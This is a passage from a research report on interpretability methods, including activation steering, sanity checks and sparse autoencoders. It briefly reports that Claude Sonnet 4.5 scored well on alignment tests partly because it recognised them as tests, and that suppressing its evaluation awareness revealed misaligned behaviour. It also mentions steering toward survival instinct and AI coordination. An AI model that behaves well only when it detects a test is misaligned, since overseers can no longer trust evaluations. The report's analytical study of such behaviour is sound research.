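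*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that changes the outputs of selected attention heads. Li and colleagues trained a probe on every head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones, then picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. They shifted the outputs of only those heads towards "true" at each word the model generated. This raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a test of common misconceptions.

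Contrastive activation addition (CAA) computes a steering direction from hundreds of two-option questions. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour appended and once with the other letter. They averaged the differences between the activations at those letters and added the result to the activations at every position after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, with 50 new questions for each behaviour.

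Four checks help to show what such results are worth. The original papers ran most of them:

| Check | Activation addition | Inference-time intervention | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Yes | Yes | Not in the main text |
| Plain prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fluency or general ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on each input | No | No | No |

### Random vectors

Adding a large vector in any direction may change a model's answers. To find out whether a particular direction matters, researchers can add a random vector of the same length and compare the results. Several random vectors are better than one, since a single vector might have an unusually small effect.

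Li and colleagues compared four directions on LLaMA-7B, each at its best strength. The unmodified model scored 30.5% and a random direction 31.2%. The direction found by CCS scored 33.4%, the direction from the labelled probe 34.8%, and the difference between the averages 42.3%. However, the random shift changed the model's next-word predictions much less, by 0.02 on a standard measure of divergence, compared with 0.27 for the difference between the averages. Li and colleagues scaled each shift by the spread of activations along its direction, so the shifts may have differed in length.

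Turner and colleagues compared a vector for anger with random vectors of the same length and found that the random ones changed GPT-2-XL's next-word probabilities more. The size of the disturbance alone therefore can't explain the anger vector's effect. But they judged whether the random vectors changed the character of the text by reading completions, without counting how many were angry. The control is especially important because, at the strength they used to produce angry text, the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation it modified.

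Panickssery and colleagues partly made up for the missing random vector by also subtracting each steering vector. A vector that only disturbed the model in a general way would be unlikely to raise a behaviour when added and lower it when subtracted. Six of the seven behaviours followed this pattern on the larger model. The exception was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, which fell from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted. These figures, from the paper's own table, do not fit its statement that CAA consistently steered all the behaviours.

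### Steering compared with a prompt

Anyone who can steer a model can also prompt it, so prompting is the natural baseline. Li and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning (further training on examples) and with a prompt containing sample questions and answers. They scored each method by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise do well by always answering "I have no comment".

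| Method on LLaMA-7B | Truthful × informative (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5 |
| Prompt with examples | 49.5 |
| Prompt and intervention together | 51.4 |

The prompt beat the intervention, and adding the intervention to the prompt gained only about two points.

CAA did better against prompts that instructed the model to show each behaviour. The next table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

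| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

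Steering beat prompting on four of the seven behaviours, and combining the two beat prompting alone on five. Weak prompts may explain part of the advantage, since the hallucination prompt slightly lowered the score. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that more effort might have produced better prompts. Fine-tuning compared better with steering than prompting did. On open-ended questions, it raised the behaviour more than steering in five of seven cases, although it failed completely on sycophancy.

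A weak prompt can make steering look good in other experiments too. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector helped GPT-2-XL predict wedding-related text slightly better than putting the word "weddings" before each sentence, and harmed its predictions of unrelated text far less. But one inserted word is a poor substitute for an instruction, and GPT-2-XL was not trained to follow instructions. In a 2024 revision of the paper, steering reduced the toxicity of another model's text from 0.134 to 0.112, while the comparison prompt increased it to 0.200.

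Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a much larger comparison. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its replies to ordinary instructions. A second language model rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

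score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply's overall score is zero if any of its ratings is zero. For example, a fluent reply about bridges that ignores the user's question gets ratings of 2, 0 and 2, so it scores 0, although the ordinary average of those ratings is 1.33. For each steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half. They also measured how well most of the methods detected a concept in text.

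| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
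| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The mean difference, the vector CAA uses, scored about a quarter as high as the prompt. The gap widened with model size, as the prompt's average rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one while the mean difference stayed at about 0.24.

The probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may not steer the model toward it. The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

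AxBench probably suits prompts unusually well, because asking a model to mention a bridge is easy. It doesn't show how prompts and vectors compare when a behaviour is hard to describe or the model resists the request. Its concepts also came from automatic descriptions of features in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of features. These descriptions tend to be about individual words rather than broader ideas.

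Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the low score of sparse autoencoders. When they used supervision to select and label the features, the autoencoders came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. This large improvement suggests that much of the problem was choosing the right feature. In the original results, though, LoRA itself performed well below prompting.

### Losses in fluency and general ability

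Steering can also make a model worse at other tasks. In AxBench, models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased, with every steering method. Steering later layers more strongly kept making the concept more evident in the output, but in earlier layers the concept became more evident and then less so. A middle range of strengths is often useful, and a paper that reports only how strongly the behaviour appears can easily miss the harm to the model's other abilities.

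The first papers checked whether steering damaged the model's other abilities. Turner and colleagues tested the wedding vector on nearly 30,000 factual sentences and found almost no change in how often GPT-2-XL predicted the right word. At a strength of 100, however, a similar vector made the model write nonsense about weddings. Li and colleagues found that their intervention made LLaMA-7B somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text, with the loss rising from 2.16 to 2.48. But it also raised accuracy on three other question sets, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%.

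Panickssery and colleagues also used MMLU and reported no significant effect, but their results are much less reassuring after allowing for guessing. They had reduced the questions to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. The unsteered model averaged 0.63, which is 0.13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector, as someone might to make the model more accurate, lowered the average to 0.57 and removed nearly half of that margin. With 570 questions, some of the change could be noise, but subtracting each behaviour's vector lowered the score for six of the seven behaviours.

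### Averages that hide reversals

None of the 2023 papers analysed how steering affected each input. Turner and colleagues disclosed that they illustrated their vectors with the most compelling of three completions. The other two papers mainly reported averages.

A simple example shows what an average can hide. Before a model chooses an answer, it gives each option a raw score called a logit. The logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the other answer is zero when the two are equally likely, and positive when the model prefers the desired one. Suppose the difference starts at zero for 100 questions. Steering raises it by 2 on 60 of them and lowers it by 1 on the other 40. The mean change is:

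(60 × 2 + 40 × (−1)) / 100 = +0.8

Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 40% of the questions, even though the average looks like a success. The probability of the desired answer rose from 50% to 88% on 60 questions and fell to 27% on the other 40, so the average rose to about 64%. The average would have been the same if every question had risen to that level. An entry in the CAA table, such as the increase from 0.49 to 0.66, could come from either pattern.

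In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on individual inputs. They applied CAA to 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each input, they fitted a line to the logit difference across the seven strengths and called its slope the steerability. A negative slope means that more steering produces less of the behaviour. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the inputs. In some datasets, including one on the preference for immediate rewards, the inputs tended to form two clusters.

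The format of the answers explained part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the desired answer was equally often A or B and, where it applied, Yes or No. This should keep the letter itself out of the vector, but steering still worked better when the desired answer was B on a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A on one about self-awareness. Much of the variation on other datasets remained unexplained.

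They also tested whether vectors still worked after the prompt changed, for example when a user's instruction discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean an identical order. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially for Qwen. Transfer also tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. This relationship was weak, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to make a model do something it doesn't normally do.

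The same datasets tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts. A test on one model is therefore useful evidence about another, at least for this kind of question. Individual vectors can still fail to transfer. When Turner and colleagues tried their examples on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the vectors for anger and harm didn't work, and neither did one meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

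The original experiments already produced a result for every question, so a researcher in 2023 could have found the reversals with existing technology by counting how many results were negative before averaging them.

### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the reversals and examined what predicts them. It tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets, so it was a close replication on mostly familiar material. Steering shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

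They made each vector in seven ways, with different combinations of instructions, worked examples and answer letters. All seven had a positive average effect and none was clearly best, but vectors for the same dataset often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. As with the 20 CCS probes at right angles to one another, several directions can do a similar job, so it is risky to call any one of them the model's representation of the behaviour.

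The best warning signs were in the activations used to make the vector. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets where the training pairs' activation differences agreed more closely with their average. For example, two pairs that both have a difference of (2, 0) agree perfectly with their average. Differences of (2, 6) and (2, −6) also average to (2, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with that average, so the vector describes neither pair well. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed clearly separate groups along the vector.

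Both measurements take little compute, and researchers can make them before steering anything. Panickssery and colleagues suggested in 2023 that plots of such groups could show whether a dataset would yield an effective vector. A 2026 follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, again found that agreement and separation were statistically significant predictors. The evidence from 2025 covers only one model and two-option questions, so a forecaster should be cautious about applying it to other settings.

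Another likely cause of uneven effects is that CAA adds the same vector every time. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the method does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present. Adding the vector might turn a hesitant answer into a refusal but have little visible effect on one that was already a refusal.

### From lettered answers to open-ended text

Two-option questions are easy to score, but people rarely use chat models that way. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing steering on open-ended text, measuring the model's confidence, making results comparable across behaviours and including a baseline. In one of its examples, a CAA vector for accepting correction made Llama 2 7B Chat agree to adopt a more formal tone when the question listed two options. Without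 the options, the steered model said it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

Reading only the output can also make steering look less effective than it is. Pres and colleagues steered the model towards immediate rewards and gave it a choice between a new car now and a better one in a year. The output was to wait, but steering had made the word "immediate" much more likely. At the point of decision, "immediate" and "latter" each had a probability of 0.39, so a different random draw could have produced the opposite answer. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the model's ten most likely words.

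A more systematic test used sets of 50 open-ended prompts with continuations written by GPT-4, and measured whether steering made the desired continuations more likely and the undesired ones less likely. Inference-time intervention did both for truthfulness. The CAA vector for immediate rewards made both kinds of continuation less likely, though it lowered the far-sighted ones more. The vector for accepting correction had small and erratic effects. Llama might never write some of GPT-4's sentences, so these results measure its behaviour only indirectly.

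The original CAA paper also tested open-ended questions, with better average results. On Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-4's ratings rose for six of the seven behaviours and stayed the same for refusal. The later results therefore show that success on multiple-choice questions isn't enough to establish that CAA works elsewhere, but not that it fails there.

### What has held up since 2025

Adding a suitable direction can shift a model's behaviour on average, and in the clearest controlled tests its effect is more specific than that of a random direction. This claim has held up on several models. The stronger claim that steering gives precise control has not held up, because the effect on a particular input is often unpredictable. There is usually little reason to steer when a prompt or ordinary training can produce the same behaviour. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* uses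 steering as a central example of a problem that standard training probably handles better.

The best-known recent application is persona vectors, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents as a way to monitor and control character traits. Researchers automatically extract the direction for a trait, such as sycophancy, from a written description of it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they then keep the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that two groups confirmed the causal role of such directions by adding them, which induced misaligned behaviour, and subtracting them, which suppressed it. Using them for monitoring also fits AxBench's finding that mean differences detect concepts much better than they produce them.

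Newer studies include some of the missing checks. For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares steered with unsteered output at successive stages of a model's training, and scores the text for coherence as well as for the trait.

Persona vectors can also help during training. If fine-tuning data would make a model more sycophantic, researchers can add the sycophancy vector while they train it and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. Earlier tests of this preventative steering measured only whether the model kept its general abilities. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added three safety benchmarks and found that the procedure also changed how three models refused requests, which a good MMLU score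 had not ruled out. The size of the change depended on the trait.

Steering has been more distinctive as a research tool, because it can change things inside a model that a prompt cannot easily control. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on alignment tests partly because it could tell that they were tests. Telling a suspicious model that a test is real might make it more suspicious. Researchers at Anthropic instead subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated, and misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Studies of introspection also use steering, adding a concept's direction to see whether the model can report the concept.

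For this purpose, a vector only has to reduce the model's awareness of being tested often enough to reveal behaviour that the ordinary test missed. The random-vector control is still important, because disturbing a model's activations might make it misbehave more often even if that awareness hasn't changed.

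## Which checks would have caught each problem, and when they were available

Saliency maps, probing, CCS and steering support different kinds of claims, but seven checks exposed most of their problems. For each check, the table shows roughly how much work it takes given the original code and data, the year by which researchers had published the technique, and the year they applied it to the method in question.

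| Check | Methods it exposed | Rough cost | Technique known | Applied to the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network or random labels | Saliency maps, probing | Minutes to hours, more with retraining | 2016 (network), 2017 (labels) | Saliency maps 2018; probing 2016 (network) and 2019 (labels) |
| Random probe or vector | CCS | Minutes | 2020 | 2023 |
| Simplest rival method | All four | Hours, or days for a good prompt | Before 2014 | Saliency maps 2018; CCS 2022; steering 2023; deception probes 2026 |
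| Proof that other answers fit equally well | Saliency maps, CCS | Pencil and paper | 1999 | Saliency maps 2022; CCS 2023 |
| Planted distractor | Probing, CCS | Hours, more with retraining | 2020 | Probing 2020; CCS 2023 |
| New data or model | Lie-detecting probes, steering | An afternoon to several weeks | Before 2014 | Probes 2023; steering 2024 |
| Variation across inputs | Steering | Minutes, using existing results | Before 2014 | 2024 |

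The date for random networks is debatable. Adebayo and colleagues cite 2011 work showing that networks with random weights can classify surprisingly well. In 2016, Alain and Bengio went further and attached probes to an untrained network to test a claim about a trained one. The 1999 date refers to a mathematical result that hidden variables cannot be recovered uniquely from data without assumptions about their structure.

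The effort required rarely explains why nobody ran a check earlier. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several random comparisons take no more computation than running the network once, and others can reuse stored activations. The checks that take a lot of work are those that require retraining a network, labelling new data or writing a prompt good enough to be a fair baseline.

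Researchers have become faster at running the checks. Four years passed between Guided Backpropagation and the test it failed, and three between the first linear probes and control tasks. By contrast, a critic tested random CCS probes about three months after CCS appeared, and someone tried negated statements on the 2023 lie-detecting probe about as quickly.

### Counting the forecastable failures

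The evidence on the four methods includes eleven failures clear enough to classify. The classes below are meant for someone deciding whether to adopt a method just after the paper introducing it is published.

- *Visible* (five failures). The formulas for gradient times input and integrated gradients leave black pixels blank whatever the weights. The first probing paper reported good scores on an untrained network. Every yes-or-no feature can reach zero CCS loss. PCA did almost as well as CCS in the original results. A prompt with examples beat inference-time intervention in that method's own paper.
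- *Obtainable* (three failures). The lie-detecting probe failed on negated statements, CCS followed whatever feature was most prominent, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs.
- *Later* (three failures). Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly depended on the weights, probes could memorise words, and networks did not always use the properties that probes found.

Eight of the eleven failures could therefore have been forecast. The three exceptions all concern methods from 2014 and 2016, and researchers had published a suitable test for each by the end of 2020. All six failures of methods introduced in 2022 and 2023 could have been forecast from the start.

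The count depends on how the failures are grouped and which dates are accepted. Treating the three problems with CCS as one gives six out of nine. Accepting 2011 as the date for random networks would move Guided Backpropagation into the obtainable class and give nine out of eleven. Under any of these counts, each of the four methods had at least one visible warning.

A sensible reader could have misjudged the evidence even when it was available. Burns and colleagues reported that CCS sometimes worked well after training on a single contrast pair, and they took this as another sign that truth is easy to find. But one pair barely constrains a direction with hundreds or thousands of entries, so readers could instead have taken the result as a sign that the loss contributed little to CCS's performance.

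A year later, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers CCS and PCA gave to individual questions. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests they found much the same feature, although any two reasonable methods will tend to fail on the same hard questions.

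### Testing an explanation against stated alternatives

In each check, a researcher sets up a case where the claim is false or something simpler would explain the result, then sees whether the method still appears to succeed. A random network tests whether the input and the network's architecture could produce the result without any learning, and a planted distractor tests whether the method finds whatever is most prominent. Adebayo and colleagues describe a similar idea using invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave an explanation the same. One invariance that conflicts with a method's intended use is enough to reject the method for that use.

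*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops this into a general position. An interpretability method sees a limited number of inputs and activations and returns an explanation, much as a pollster questions a limited number of voters and returns an estimate. The explanation should therefore come with a measure of uncertainty and a test against named alternatives. The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

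- *Estimation error*: the result changes with the random seed or the sample of data.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch*: the researcher measured something other than what the claim is about.

Most probing failures are mismatches between the measurement and the claim. Accuracy measures what a classifier can read, but the claim was about what the network had learned or used. Comparing the results with those from random networks catches many of these mismatches. CCS is a case of non-identifiability, which needs a different remedy. If two explanations predict exactly the same data, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

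What a result means also depends on the alternative it is compared with. The paper tested probes for parts of speech on BERT. Every layer looked good compared with always guessing the most common label, but only the middle layers stood out compared with 100 randomised copies of BERT. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the word vectors, and comparing with the random copies measures only how much training added.

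The paper argues that most of the proposed fixes, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is its answer to the objection that the problems are separate engineering faults, which better methods will fix without a general theory. The table supports this answer. Random controls were familiar in probing by 2020, but the original CCS paper, published two years later, did not include a random probe.

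### Identifiability

Suppose how politely a model writes depends on the score 2h₁ + h₂, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the entries of an activation. Adding the vector (1, 0, 0) to the activation raises the score by 2. Adding (0, 2, 0) also raises it by 2, and so does adding (1, 0, 5), because the score doesn't depend on h₃. A researcher who tries only the first vector may report that h₁ represents politeness, but someone who tries only the second would have equally good evidence for h₂.

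An explanation is identifiable if the evidence picks it out from all the others under consideration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise by giving each candidate explanation e an average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer predicted by e)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. The questions can include ones about experiments, such as what the network would output if someone changed one of its activations. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest L.

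One remedy is to ask more questions. If another of the model's outputs depends on h₃, measuring it distinguishes (1, 0, 5) from the other two vectors. But (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) remain tied until someone measures an output that depends differently on h₁ and h₂. When at least one candidate fits every answer perfectly, extra questions can reduce the number of perfect candidates but can't increase it.

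The other remedy is to restrict the candidates. The shortest vector that raises the politeness score by 2 is (0.8, 0.4, 0), and it is unique, but choosing it reflects a preference for short vectors rather than an observation of the model. Such preferences may still leave more than one candidate. In the toy network at the start of this report, where two nodes each copy the input, the two smallest explanations are mirror images, so a general preference for simplicity cannot choose between them. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

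Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to steering. For small changes, a matrix J gives the effect of a steering vector v on the model's output scores. If J sends some other vector v₀ to zero, then:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore have the same effect, and nobody can tell from the output which one represents the concept. The argument requires directions that don't affect the later layers, but the proof doesn't cover the possibility that these directions may differ between prompts.

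Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested two chat models on five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on one model and 0.13 on the other. Effects below 0.2 are customarily considered negligible. But the random vectors had a length of one, and the formula for the steering vectors does not scale them to that length, so the random vectors may have been small relative to the steering vectors.

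The study also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. For one trait, the vectors were about 123 degrees apart but had similar effects. This could mean that many different directions work, or that neither vector did much. The theory is sound for small changes, but this evidence is too weak to count as a twelfth failure.

### Variation between defensible analyses

The checks in the table mostly change the model, the data or the rival but keep the researcher's analysis the same. By 2016, psychology researchers had described how to rerun an analysis under every defensible combination of choices. Two studies from 2026 did something similar for interpretability.

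*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections that supposedly carry out a particular task. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. He repeated the search 1,320 times with different search methods, ways of disabling connections, altered inputs, prompts and random seeds. With four evaluation measures and three thresholds for each run, this made 15,840 analyses. All the settings came from published software, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main runs.

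In 8,279 of these analyses, no circuit met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a two-part statement of its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate, which is the share of all pairs of analyses whose statements differ in at least one part, was 0.73.

The figure means that two analyses drawn at random from the grid would lead to different statements 73% of the time. It doesn't mean that 73% of the analyses were wrong, and the model's behaviour did not flip. With nine possible statements, the rate could not have been much above 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of the analyses, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28%.

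Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and about 18% of all pairs compared a circuit of the smallest size with one of the largest. Such circuits would almost have to get different descriptions. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored the size class, the flip rate fell to 0.27, meaning that more than a quarter of these pairs still placed the same behaviour in different parts of the model. Random circuits of matching sizes had a flip rate of 0.38, so the search does find something about the network.

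No single convention would solve the problem. The most effective one, requiring everyone to use the same evaluation measure, lowered the original rate only to 0.59. The circuits also differed in what they could do. Two circuits typically got about the same share of examples right, but they agreed on which ones hardly more than chance would predict.

The study covers one model and one task, and its grid gives unusual combinations of settings the same weight as common ones. Analysts probably tend to use a few default settings, so they may disagree less often than the flip rate suggests. They could also agree only because they share a default, which would make a result look more robust than it is.

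van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined the automated scores that researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A second model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, and the score measures how well it does. The study varied the collection of texts, the random sample drawn from it, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. It also compared three autoencoder designs, which are what the scores are supposed to judge.

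Scoring choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder design did, on all four types of score and both language models. For one score on the smaller model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. If a paper reports that one design beats another by a modest margin, the difference may therefore be due almost entirely to which random sample was drawn.

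As with steering, the average scores were stable but individual cases changed a lot. One average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But for three of the four types of score, the ten best features from one random sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would produce, or less. This matters much more to someone who picks a few high-scoring features to study than to someone who only needs the average.

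Some of this variation may be real, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but that can't explain why scores differ between random samples from the same collection. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring on several samples before interpreting any comparison. Their estimates are approximate, because they come from at most 267 features per condition, one layer of each model and a single scoring model.

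### Limits of the checks

Passing a check rules out only the alternative it tested. CCS beat random probes by a wide margin in some settings, but that didn't show it had found truth. Yona and Greenfeld also suggest that the random-network test may be too weak to distinguish between saliency methods when the tasks are carefully chosen, since both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed their version.

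A failed check can also mislead. The result for Guided Backpropagation depended on the task, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that no sanity check can settle whether a saliency method is valid for every task. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that ignores the weights might still be informative about the architecture, but most users of saliency maps want to know more than that.

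The most serious limit is that this list of checks comes from known failures. A researcher in 2022 could have thought of dozens of plausible checks, and the table leaves out those that would have found nothing. The dates are similarly biased, because a precedent for a test is easy to find once we know which test mattered.

The table also contains no sound methods that failed a check, so it can't show how often the checks raise false alarms. If each of seven independent checks wrongly failed a sound method 5% of the time, rejecting every method that failed at least one check would discard 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, of the sound ones. To estimate the real rate, researchers would have to settle the list of checks first and then apply it to methods that weren't used to choose it.

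## Trying the checks on later methods

The seven checks came from the failures of four methods, so later methods are a fairer test of them. Sparse autoencoders, the study of single neurons, natural language autoencoders and experiments on introspection have all attracted strong claims and, in most cases, serious criticism. The test isn't blind, because anyone listing checks in 2026 already knew how sparse autoencoders had fared. The outcomes for the other three are recent or still open.

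### Sparse autoencoders

A layer with 1,000 entries has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to represent far more than 1,000 concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. This overlap causes interference between features. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). An input that contains only the second feature, at strength 5, gives the activation (3, 4). A probe along the first direction then reads 3, although the first feature is absent.

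A nonlinear readout can suppress much of this interference if few features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share one dimension. Every linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each feature, but a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap in a trained network whose features nobody knows. In its basic form, it computes:

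f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here h is the activation, f is a much longer list of feature strengths, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises total feature strength, so training favours reconstructions that use few features. The columns of W₂ are the feature directions. Their length is fixed at one, because otherwise training could shrink the second term by making the directions long and the strengths small.

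If the activation is again (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can reproduce the activation exactly with 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 units of the third. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so minimising it selects the single feature. This choice is built into the loss, like the choice of the shortest vector in the politeness example. The loss has no term for whether the network's later layers use that feature.

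Anthropic made the first prominent claim for the method in 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. In a blind comparison, a human evaluator rated the autoencoder's features as much more interpretable than the model's neurons. The features also scored higher than the neurons on automated tests of how well a written description predicts activity. Anthropic later trained three larger autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

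So the method passed a comparison with a simpler method from the start. It did worse on the random-network check. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, scored the features with the same kind of automated test, and got scores similar to those for trained models.

A random transformer has learned nothing, but each word still enters as its own vector, and the random layers mix these vectors without making different words look alike. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only on "bread". The description "the word bread" predicts this feature's activity perfectly, so the feature gets an excellent score.

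Defenders can reply that this result discredits the score more than the features. A feature for one word and a feature for sarcasm may score equally well, but only the second would be surprising in a random network. The 2023 researchers had tried their method on a one-layer model with randomised weights and found many single-word features, along with others they could not interpret. Heap and colleagues recommended using random baselines routinely, together with measures of how abstract a feature is.

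Another control randomises the dictionary instead of the network. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on those evaluations is therefore doubtful evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

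*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with plain probes. The tests covered conditions in which the autoencoder's ready-made concepts should help a classifier most, such as scarce examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. The autoencoder probes sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results.

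Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025 on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe performed almost perfectly, including on new kinds of prompt. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. The team gave the autoencoder method a lower priority.

The best reply is that these were the wrong tasks. A probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, whereas an autoencoder produces thousands of features that nobody specified in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that people should use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the baseline to a language model that reads the same texts and suggests patterns. An autoencoder then has to find things that the language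 model would miss. Other defenders blame poor use of the method. In support of this view, *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports much better steering results when features are selected for their effect on the output.

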